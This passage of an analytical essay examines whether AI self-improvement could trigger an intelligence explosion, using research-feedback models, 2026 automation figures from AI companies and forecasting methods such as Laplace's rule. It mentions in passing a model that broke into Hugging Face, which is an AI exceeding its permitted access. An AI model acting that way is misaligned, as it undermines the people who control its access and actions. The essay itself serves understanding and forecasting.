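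The number of researchers is a particularly crude measure of effort. If the average newcomer contributes less than the people who were already there, real effort has grown more slowly than the headcount, and r is higher than it looks. If much of the progress came from bigger computers, r is lower than it looks. Collecting more years of the same data doesn't reduce these errors. It would be more informative to run an experiment, such as giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and measuring how much each team improves the software.

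### More researchers, the same chips

AIs that do research have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes "hot debates" over whether this would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The answer matters especially for near-term forecasts, because new chip factories take years to build. *Situational Awareness* projected superintelligence by the end of this decade, and *AI-2027* projected it by 2027.

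Suppose we change the model slightly so that thinking and computing power contribute equally to research. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then makes research only about 1.41 (√2) times as fast. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than 1.41 times as much research as the one before, which means r must be above 2. Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, would no longer be high enough.

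In the extreme case, the chips are already fully in use and extra researchers contribute nothing. Research then continues at a constant speed while improvements get harder, so each doubling takes longer than the last, however large r is. Even at r = 5, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If doubling the software's efficiency lets researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, then thinking and experimenting both double, and r again needs only to be above 1. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could plan experiments better, remove mistakes beforehand and stop a test as soon as they had the answer. They could also work more on improvements that need little computation, such as *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task.

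This works if small experiments are enough. But if researchers can test an idea only in a model as large as the best one available, efficiency doesn't help, because they use the savings to make each new model larger. The number of full-sized tests that fit on the chips stays the same.

There is some evidence that small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that past researchers may have found so many improvements because each new generation of chips let them experiment at a new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would lose that source of easy ideas.

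People could also be a bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. If AI did everything except choose which large experiments to run, and people needed as long as before to choose them, choosing would eventually take up nearly all the time. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, but AI research would then stop accelerating.

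### How short can the loop get?

In the table, every improvement helps the AI researchers as soon as they find it. In practice, they may have to wait for a new model, which can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that improvements can also shorten the training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner.

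In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time needed to complete one feedback loop the *generation time*, and shows why growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Each loop improves the AI by a finite amount, so becoming infinitely capable would require infinitely many loops in a finite time. If the first loop took a year and each later loop took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years. But if the loops took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they would shrink too slowly, and their total length would grow without limit.

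The improvements themselves don't have to grow at all. They can even shrink, provided that they add up without limit.

The case of r = 1.2 changes if a new model arrives every six months and improvements bring no benefit until the next model is ready. The first model doubles the software's efficiency, and the ninth multiplies it by more than five. After 54 months, the software is about 17,000 times as efficient as at the start. This growth is faster than any exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite. In the original version, it would have become infinite after 55 months.

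Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. A loop that rewrites scaffolding may take seconds, but a system can improve only so much by rewriting the scaffolding around an unchanged model. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. In a scenario he finds plausible, progress first follows today's exponential, then speeds up as machines replace people in the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off.

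Ord's result rules out the most extreme version of the intelligence explosion but leaves the Singularity possible. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, people would face a decade of progress every year. The result also means that a period of acceleration isn't enough to show that progress is heading for a vertical line. AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern for ever without reaching one.

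### Ceilings and bad luck

Software on fixed chips can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall to zero. The outcome depends on how far above human level that happens. If r started at 1.4 and fell by 0.02 with every doubling of efficiency, progress would accelerate for 20 doublings, until r reached 1 and the software was about a million times as efficient. If r fell by 0.2 each time, the acceleration would end after two doublings, when the software was only four times as efficient.

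Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the greatest possible intelligence. Eth and Davidson make a similar point, and add that the first AI able to do all AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, there is a lot of room to make training more efficient. Thorstad's physical limits, such as overheating and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, apply to chips more than to software, so they would matter most if an intelligence explosion also needed better hardware.

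Even if the limit is far off, progress could stall before reaching it. AI research could get to a point where every small change makes the system worse, although a very different design would be much better. Chalmers's educated guess is that this wouldn't stop progress for long, because there are so many ways to change a system and researchers can jump to a different design when they see a promising one.

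Luck would also affect how fast the improvements came. In Ord's equations, small random deviations don't usually change whether growth explodes, as long as progress never stops or goes backwards, but they can easily mislead an observer. If each doubling takes either 0.7 or 1.13 times as long as the last, with equal chances, the long-run average is about the same 0.89 as before. But there is a 5% chance that the doubling time will be longer after ten steps than it was at the start. Someone who saw only those ten steps would reasonably think that the explosion had fizzled out. A lucky run could just as easily make growth look explosive when it will actually fizzle out.

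A run of bad luck could matter more if it stopped the loop. If a generation of AI found no way to improve on itself, there would be no next generation to keep looking. Even then, people could restart the process with a new idea or more chips, as long as they kept working on it.

### What happens if nobody intervenes

More efficient software would not be enough for a Singularity. The table describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, but a million of them might never think of something that one much cleverer researcher would. Chalmers raises the related worry that an explosion in programming ability might not bring one in other abilities, such as science or war. Much recent AI progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and Ord warns that AI may improve much less at work where there is no clear way to score the result.

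An explosion would follow from capability alone only if AI did essentially all the research, including the parts that are hard to score. With a fixed supply of chips, r would also have to stay above 1 until AI was far beyond human level, even after allowing for scarce experiments. The gains would then have to carry over to most other intellectual work. Good's argument gives a reason to expect some feedback but doesn't establish any of these conditions, and current estimates of r don't rule them out.

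If r is below 1, the long-run pace of progress depends on the supply of chips. At r = 0.8, progress gets slower and slower if the number of chips is fixed. But if the computing power available for research doubled every two years, software would eventually settle into doubling every six months, because new chips would add AI researchers as fast as ideas got harder to find. The closer r is to 1, the faster this steady growth becomes. AI could also help design the chips, although each round of improvement would require building or refitting a factory.

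Even without a treaty to stop it, an explosion would therefore fail to happen if r on fixed chips were well below 1 and the supply of chips grew slowly. It would also fail to happen if AI made itself cheaper to run but not much smarter. Bostrom's completion conjecture could still be true then, but reaching superintelligence might take people a century or two, which would be too gradual to count as a Singularity.

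## Has self-improvement already begun?

The comparison with supercooled water assumes that the Singularity hasn't started. In 2026 some of the people building AI began to say that it had. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in July, and Axios reports that Musk had been saying the same since January. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, placed us slightly earlier, in the "foothills of the singularity".

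If Altman and Musk are right that the Singularity has already begun, there is no point in asking whether something will trigger it. To check their claim, we need to know how much AI research is now done by AI, and whether that work makes each advance speed up the next or just makes progress faster.

### Altman's claim and the replies

In February 2025 Musk declared that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", the point of no return. That June, Altman said we were past it and that "the takeoff has started" (both quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). We can't tell from either quotation what we would have seen if the takeoff had not started, so it is hard to say whether they were right.

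Altman's company is more careful. Six weeks after the podcast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described "progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement) but said the company doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. So Altman is using "singularity" to mean a period of very fast progress that still lacks the mechanism most people expect to cause a Singularity.

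Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reply to him in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They point out that a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, are fixed by the time anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did not change by doing so. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

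Fixed weights matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest. Good's machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to rewrite itself. If each version of Claude did all the research for the next one, there could be an intelligence explosion even if no version learned anything after its training. Riemer and Peter's stronger argument is that people still start every round of improvement.

Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that AI has improved parts of itself. A system called AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he compares this to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many components of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another. Reactions that work in isolation may fail once other compounds are present.

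The comparison shows how large the gap between improved parts and a self-sustaining process can be. But AI developers have an advantage over the chemists, who have no working cell that runs with human help. AI developers already have a working loop in which people do some of the steps, and they can hand those steps over to AI one at a time.

Klainerman also doubts that AI can invent new concepts. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, and his explanation transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's recent proofs, even of famous conjectures, don't show that it could do what Galois did.

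But AI research may not need radical new ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI can't yet invent them, but thinks the field mostly moves forward when people make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, even uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than if it had ideas of its own.

### Assisting, leading and building successors

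Much of this disagreement comes from treating three stages as one. When AI *assists*, people direct the work closely and use AI for pieces of it, such as writing code or finding a bug. When AI *leads* part of the research, a person gives it a goal and supervises while it does most of the task. When AI *builds successors*, it chooses the problems, runs the experiments and trains the next model without people.

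AI already assists with nearly all AI research at the leading companies. *From AGI to ASI* defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough that it has already begun. Anthropic defines it as beginning only when AI builds its successors, and no company claims to have reached that stage.

In September 2026, Anthropic first published its R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure AI's role in its research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt.

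In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) Claude collaborated closely on roughly another two-thirds, which put more than 90% of the work at AL3, the level for close collaboration, or above. None of the work was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. The models might overrate Claude's contribution, though a constant bias couldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26%. A bigger problem is that the figures measure AI's share of the work, not its share of the progress. If AI makes small experiments easier to run, researchers will run many more of them, and the share of work that AI leads will rise even if people still do everything that matters most.

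OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

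These numbers measure how much the researchers use AI, not how much it helps them. An agent that spends eight hours failing to solve a problem counts as much as one that solves it. OpenAI did use an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

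Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the AI companies, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and better models have come out since, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents still need people to steer them.

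Clark found a similar division in published tests. One Anthropic test asks a model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On PostTrainBench, where agents further train small open models, the best agents scored 25% to 28% this spring, while the versions made by the models' own developers scored 51%. Clark concludes that AI can now automate much, perhaps all, of AI *engineering*, but that nobody yet knows how much of AI *research* it can automate.

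The models' judgement is also improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time.

Nearly all of this information comes from companies with a product to sell. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the companies' voluntary releases patchy and finds that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated research is heading. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the main public data, benchmark scores, may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over.

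### What happens when four-fifths of the work takes no time

Thorstad argues that the slowest steps limit the whole process, and this applies to AI that leads research under supervision. If a new model takes ten months of work and AI learns to do eight months of it instantly, people still need two months to do the rest. Research can then be at most five times as fast as before.

Claude leads 26% of the work in Anthropic's index. If that work took no time and the other 74% went at its old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because the work it leads still takes some time.

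This pattern is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when people couldn't review code fast enough to keep up with Claude. OpenAI also expects this pattern. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and computing power may become a tighter limit.

Anthropic's code output has grown much more than its pace of research. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also finds no sustained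 doubling of the pace due to AI.

Staff give higher figures when asked about their own work. Anthropic researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a survey by the testing organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. We should be wary of such answers. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

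But a small speedup today is only weak evidence that the speedup will stay small. Automating the first half of the work can make research at most twice as fast. Automating 90% of it instead of 80% raises the limit from five times as fast to ten, and reaching 95% doubles it again. The last few tasks to be automated can therefore speed up research far more than the first ones, so the pace could change little for years and then a great deal in months. In a related criticism, METR said Anthropic's report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

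### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep progress accelerating, rather than speed it up only once, without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. This is much the same as asking whether r is above 1, but they try to answer it using the capabilities of current models.

The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 2.7 times as much effort should yield about 2.7 times the efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 6.5-point gain makes research effort at least 2.7 times as large, or about 15% larger for each point.

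Nobody has measured the actual figure. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, which they think is very likely too generous. Even on that assumption, research effort would have grown by only 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

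If we use Anthropic's statement that its research is not yet twice as fast, the figure drops to 4% or less, and the loop would need to be at least three and a half times as strong to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), also argues that the loop is several times too weak.

These estimates are averages over all 16 points, but AI's help to researchers seems to have grown mostly towards the end. The table shows how much this matters. A strength of 1 means the loop just sustains itself.

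| Total gain in research effort from AI | Period in which it came | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | All 16 points | 4% | 0.3 |
| 4 times | All 16 points | 9% | 0.6 |
| 2 times | Last 8 points only | 9% | 0.6 |
| 4 times | Last 8 points only | 19% | 1.1 |

If the researchers' own estimate were right, and AI had been no help until halfway through, the loop would already be strong enough. This is unlikely because their estimate is probably too high, but the 9% average alone doesn't rule it out.

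The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of ten times. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to just under 8% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough but a 4% gain would not. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before, each unit of effort may be producing less progress than in the calculation.

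Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an acceleration could be a temporary "growth spurt". AI is best at improving things that a computer can score, and some of these have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could speed up while AI makes such improvements, then slow down when the remaining ones depend on something it is bad at.

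### A pile below critical mass

The steady climb to a threshold fits these measurements best of the four pictures of the present world. AI's share of AI research has grown over many months without any single event to set it off, whereas a supercooled bottle stays entirely liquid until it starts to freeze.

An AI self-improvement loop that can't yet sustain itself is like a nuclear pile below critical mass. A neutron from outside starts a chain reaction that dies out, and the chains get longer as engineers add material. If the AI loop has a strength of 0.5, an improvement made by people leads to a second one half as large, then a third one quarter as large, and so on, until the total is twice what people contributed. At a strength of 0.9, the total is ten times what they contributed. Progress can therefore become much faster before the loop can sustain itself, and people inside an AI company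 might easily mistake this for the Singularity.

The Singularity has not happened yet, if that means AI has not started building its own successors and the feedback loop probably can't sustain itself. But AI is already helping to improve AI, and a Singularity may only require this feedback to get stronger, without any trigger.

People could still choose to hold back AI development. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research far more efficient but people keep control of its direction. However, people can control the direction of research without slowing it down. In August, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to training other models. A decision to hold back would have to cover more than one model to slow progress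 much.

It also remains possible that no Singularity can start. If the self-improvement loop levels off at a strength of 0.7, AI will make research permanently faster but never cause an explosion. We should take this possibility more seriously if Claude's share of the work rises to 50% and then 80% while each new ECI point adds no more to research effort than it does now.

The clearest sign that the loop had passed the threshold would be progress that kept speeding up while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. But the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies' staff two- to threefold, so this growth might explain faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that measures how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. The usual tests are also reaching their limits. METR could say only that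 Mythos Preview handles tasks that take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, because its tests don't reliably measure anything longer.

A sudden jump would be a reason to reconsider the supercooled bottle analogy. If one new training method raised the loop's strength from 0.5 to well above 1 within a single generation of models, the steady rise of 2026 would have been little help in predicting when the Singularity would start.

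## How should one forecast an event that is possible but has never happened?

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from how often houses have burned down before. The Singularity has never happened, so a forecaster has no such frequency and must start from an assumption instead. Two people who agree about everything that has happened so far can make very different forecasts because they start from different assumptions.

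The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the event, if it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely to happen in any given year. If we knew that the hazard was 3% a year, it would still be 3% after 60 years without the event. But nobody knows the hazard, and 60 years without the event are some evidence that it is low, because they are more likely if it is.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much to learn from a run like this. He asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer assumes that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, we think every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If an event has failed to happen for n years, the same reasoning gives

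chance that it happens next year = 1 / (n + 2)

AI researchers usually date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Applied to the 70 years since then without a Singularity, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance (about 1.4%) of one next year and about a 12% chance of one in the next ten years.

If the Singularity still hasn't happened after t more years, the estimate for the following year will be 1/(72 + t). Like the earlier example of 1/(100 + t), this falls so slowly that it implies the event is certain to happen eventually. Anyone who uses Laplace's rule has therefore already assumed that the Singularity is inevitable. The rule starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives no weight to a chance of exactly 0, the value required for the event never to happen.

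Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out a more practical problem. Applying the rule to AGI in 1956 would have given a 50% chance of it arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have been different.

### Counting research instead of years

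Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Every year this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He replaces Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with a much lower one, 1/N. In his preferred version, after n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). To choose N, he compares AGI with other ambitious goals. He lists 11 that scientific fields achieved in a median of 75 years, but notes that a list of successes is biased. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He settles on an N of about 300 and considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable.

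If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1 in 300, the failures from 1956 to 2020 lower it only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so people who never expected quick success have little reason to be discouraged. The starting chance matters even more if we allow that AGI may never come. Suppose two forecasters both gave "never" a 10% chance in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the one who used Laplace's starting chance of 1 in 2 would be 89% sure that it will never come, while the one who used Davidson's 1 in 300 would be only 12% sure.

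Davidson then counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as one attempt, rather than each year. He chose his starting chance with a typical field in mind, and American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year. AI research was growing by about 11%, so each year included roughly two and a half times as many attempts as it would in a typical field. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. In a third version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, and the chance is 15%. That figure is higher partly because he gives half the weight to a recent starting date, reasoning that earlier computers may have been too weak for AGI to be possible.

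Finally, he gives each version a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. He gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%).

These figures are now out of date. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were, and he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 fell far short of AGI. After five years of rapid progress, the same omission is a reason to think his figures are too low. The inputs have also grown faster than he allowed for. In the more cautious of his two scenarios, the largest training run of 2036 would use $100 million of computing power, and AI companies passed that figure more than a decade early.

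### The same 60 years, read in two ways

How much we should learn from the wait depends on whether a Singularity is more like the supercooled bottle or the steady climb. Suppose that either the hazard of a Singularity is 3% a year or a Singularity will never happen, and that we start by thinking these equally likely. Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine 60 years ago, and there has been no Singularity since.

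If the chance of a Singularity was 3% each year, the probability of 60 years without one was 0.97^60, or about 16%. If a Singularity can never happen, that probability was 100%. If we initially considered these two hypotheses equally likely, the probability of the first therefore falls from 50% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 1), or about 14%.

This reasoning is right if the world has been ready for the event all along and has lacked only a trigger. But the chance of the event in any given year may have been close to zero until computers became powerful enough, in which case most of the 60 years should not count as evidence about how likely it is now.

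The table shows the results if the hazard jumped from zero to 3% at some point during the 60 years. One of Davidson's starting dates is 2000, roughly when people could first afford about as much computing power as he thinks a human brain has.

| When the hazard reached 3% | Probability of this, not "never" | Chance of a Singularity in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years ago | 14% | 4% |
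| In 2000 | 31% | 8% |
| Five years ago | 46% | 12% |
| Now | 50% | 13% |

So two people can start with equal confidence, watch the same 60 years and end up with forecasts that differ by a factor of more than three. Counting years can't settle their disagreement, so they need evidence about when a Singularity first became possible, such as the measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research.

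The second reading also gives believers an easy excuse, since they can always say that computers are still slightly too weak. To avoid this, a forecaster has to name a level of computation in advance. Davidson considers two candidates, though he doesn't literally believe either. One is the amount of computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he puts at about 10²⁴ operations. The other is the amount all animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Each hypothesis gives an even chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches that level.

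Training runs have since exceeded the first level more than a hundredfold, but no system yet does virtually every cognitive task as well as any human. This is mild evidence against the hypothesis, which gave only an even chance of success at that level. The second level is so far away that defenders of the hypothesis could cite it to excuse failure for generations.

### Good's century and Vinge's window

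Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and it wasn't. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance that it wouldn't be built by then. A contemporary who thought the machine had a 10% chance of being built would have put that figure at 90%. The miss therefore favours the contemporary's forecast by 9 to 4, which is real evidence against Good's timing but far from conclusive. It is little evidence against inevitability, because both could have believed the machine was bound to be built eventually, and Good's argument that machines could design better machines doesn't include a date.

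Vinge gave his dates, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years. Someone who says every year that the Singularity is 30 years away never has to admit a mistake. Vinge called this "relative-time ambiguity" and wanted to avoid it.

Most of Vinge's window has passed, but four years remain. Suppose that by "surprised" he meant a 10% chance that the Singularity would come before 2005 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2030 or never. Suppose also that the remaining 80% was spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. The last four years then hold about 12 percentage points, against 10 for everything later. Someone who started with these numbers and has since learned only that the Singularity hasn't happened yet should now see a 55% chance that it comes by the end of 2030 and a 45% chance that it comes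 later or never, up from 10%.

If no Singularity has happened by 2031, that will count against the hardware trend Vinge used to choose his dates. It will count much less against his argument that competition makes the Singularity unavoidable, because rivals could compete just as hard in 2050. A Singularity in 2029 would show that the event was possible and that his timing was good, but it wouldn't prove that the event was unavoidable, because people might have been able to prevent it.

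Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s in a world without a Singularity. Processors did stop getting much faster at single tasks around then, but manufacturers kept improving chips by making them do more things at once. This continued improvement is slightly better evidence for Vinge than the fact that his deadline has not passed, because hardware could have levelled off and didn't.

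### Curves that reach infinity

Another method is to ignore AI and extrapolate a curve fitted to long-run history. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, did this for world population, producing the forecast that Thorstad uses as a warning. The paper fitted 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years to a curve in which the percentage growth rate rises with population. Such a curve becomes infinite on a particular date, which the paper gave as Friday, 13 November 2026.

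The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the paper's population curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. From about 1993 the real population fell below the curve, partly because birth rates had dropped.

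The forecast was conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia, but growth did not continue that way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to control population first. The margin of error measured how precisely the old data fixed the date, assuming that the old pattern continued, so it could not account for falling birth rates.

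*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applies a more sophisticated version of the method to the world's total economic output since 10,000 BC. The paper illustrates the idea with an economy that runs on workers, machines, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy can then invest four times as much, so in the next round each input triples and output grows ninefold.

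He adds random shocks to this pattern to represent events such as the Black Death, and simulates 10,000 possible futures from 2019. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median of 2047 and says that, according to the fit, the explosion is "all but inevitable."

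The 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of no explosion accounts only for random shocks and uncertainty about the model's settings. As Roodman says in a footnote, it leaves out the possibility that the model is the wrong kind of model, so it doesn't show that an explosion is inevitable. If there is a 10% chance that growth follows some other law, under which it never explodes, then the overall chance of no explosion is about 10%, and the 1 in 10⁶⁹ adds almost nothing to it.

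There is good reason to doubt Roodman's model. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. Its smooth curve towards 2047 has world output rising from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037. That would take average growth of about 11% a year, and the world economy has been growing by about 3%.

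In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) observes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. He explains this partly by the demographic transition, in which families become smaller as countries grow richer. The loop in Jones's model, in which extra output leads to more people and more ideas, broke once richer parents stopped having more children. Von Foerster's curve failed for much the same reason.

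AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AIs to do research even if people had no more children than before. Growth might then accelerate again. But the model assumes that the loop already works, so it is a poor way to predict when the Singularity will happen. We would need a separate forecast of when AI will restore the loop.

Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. New ideas take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is probably unstable and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. Both conclusions are much weaker than "all but inevitable".

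### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, uses neither waiting times nor curves. He divides Vinge's story into steps and sets a deadline of 100 years:

- A: people build computers with at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

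B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The chance of a Singularity is therefore the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given B.

Nielsen asks which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understood about brains or intelligence, rather than offering his own estimates. He allows 10% to 90% for each of the first two steps and 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying these gives a range of 0.2% to just over 70%. For someone with more moderate views, he gets roughly 1% to 50%.

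He argues mainly against people who dismiss the Singularity as nonsense. To assign it a probability much below 0.2%, they would have to claim an understanding of intelligence that he thinks nobody has. Under his method, certainty that it will happen is just as hard to justify. To be 95% confident of a Singularity within the century, one would have to be more than 98% confident, on average, of each step.

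Several readers objected that the answer depends on the number of steps. One proposed an extra step between B and C, that the machines would care about the physical world instead of living in virtual ones. Nielsen replied that the extra step would not change the answer, since the probabilities of the smaller steps must multiply to the probability of the larger one.

His reply is correct for somebody who already has a probability for the larger step. But he chose his ranges because going above 90% or below 10% felt overconfident, and people would feel the same about each smaller step. If we divided the story into ten steps and never went above 90% for any of them, even the most confident forecaster could not go above 35% overall. So the method is useful for finding which step two people disagree about, but the range it produces means little by itself.

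Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route also makes it easy to forget other routes. Nielsen's first step requires intelligent computers, but Vinge listed other routes and counted their variety as a reason for confidence. If two independent routes each had a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be 51%.

### What would count against "eventually"?

Nielsen's 100-year limit lets us check whether the Singularity arrives in time. A prediction that it will happen "eventually" has no deadline, so after any quiet period believers can lower their estimate of the hazard and remain just as certain. Compare "never" with a constant hazard of 0.1% a year instead of 3%, again starting at 50% each. After 60 quiet years, the probability of the 0.1% hazard has fallen only to 48.5%, and if that hazard is the true one, a Singularity is still certain in the long run.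 The 60 years are strong evidence against a constant 3% hazard but almost no evidence against inevitability.

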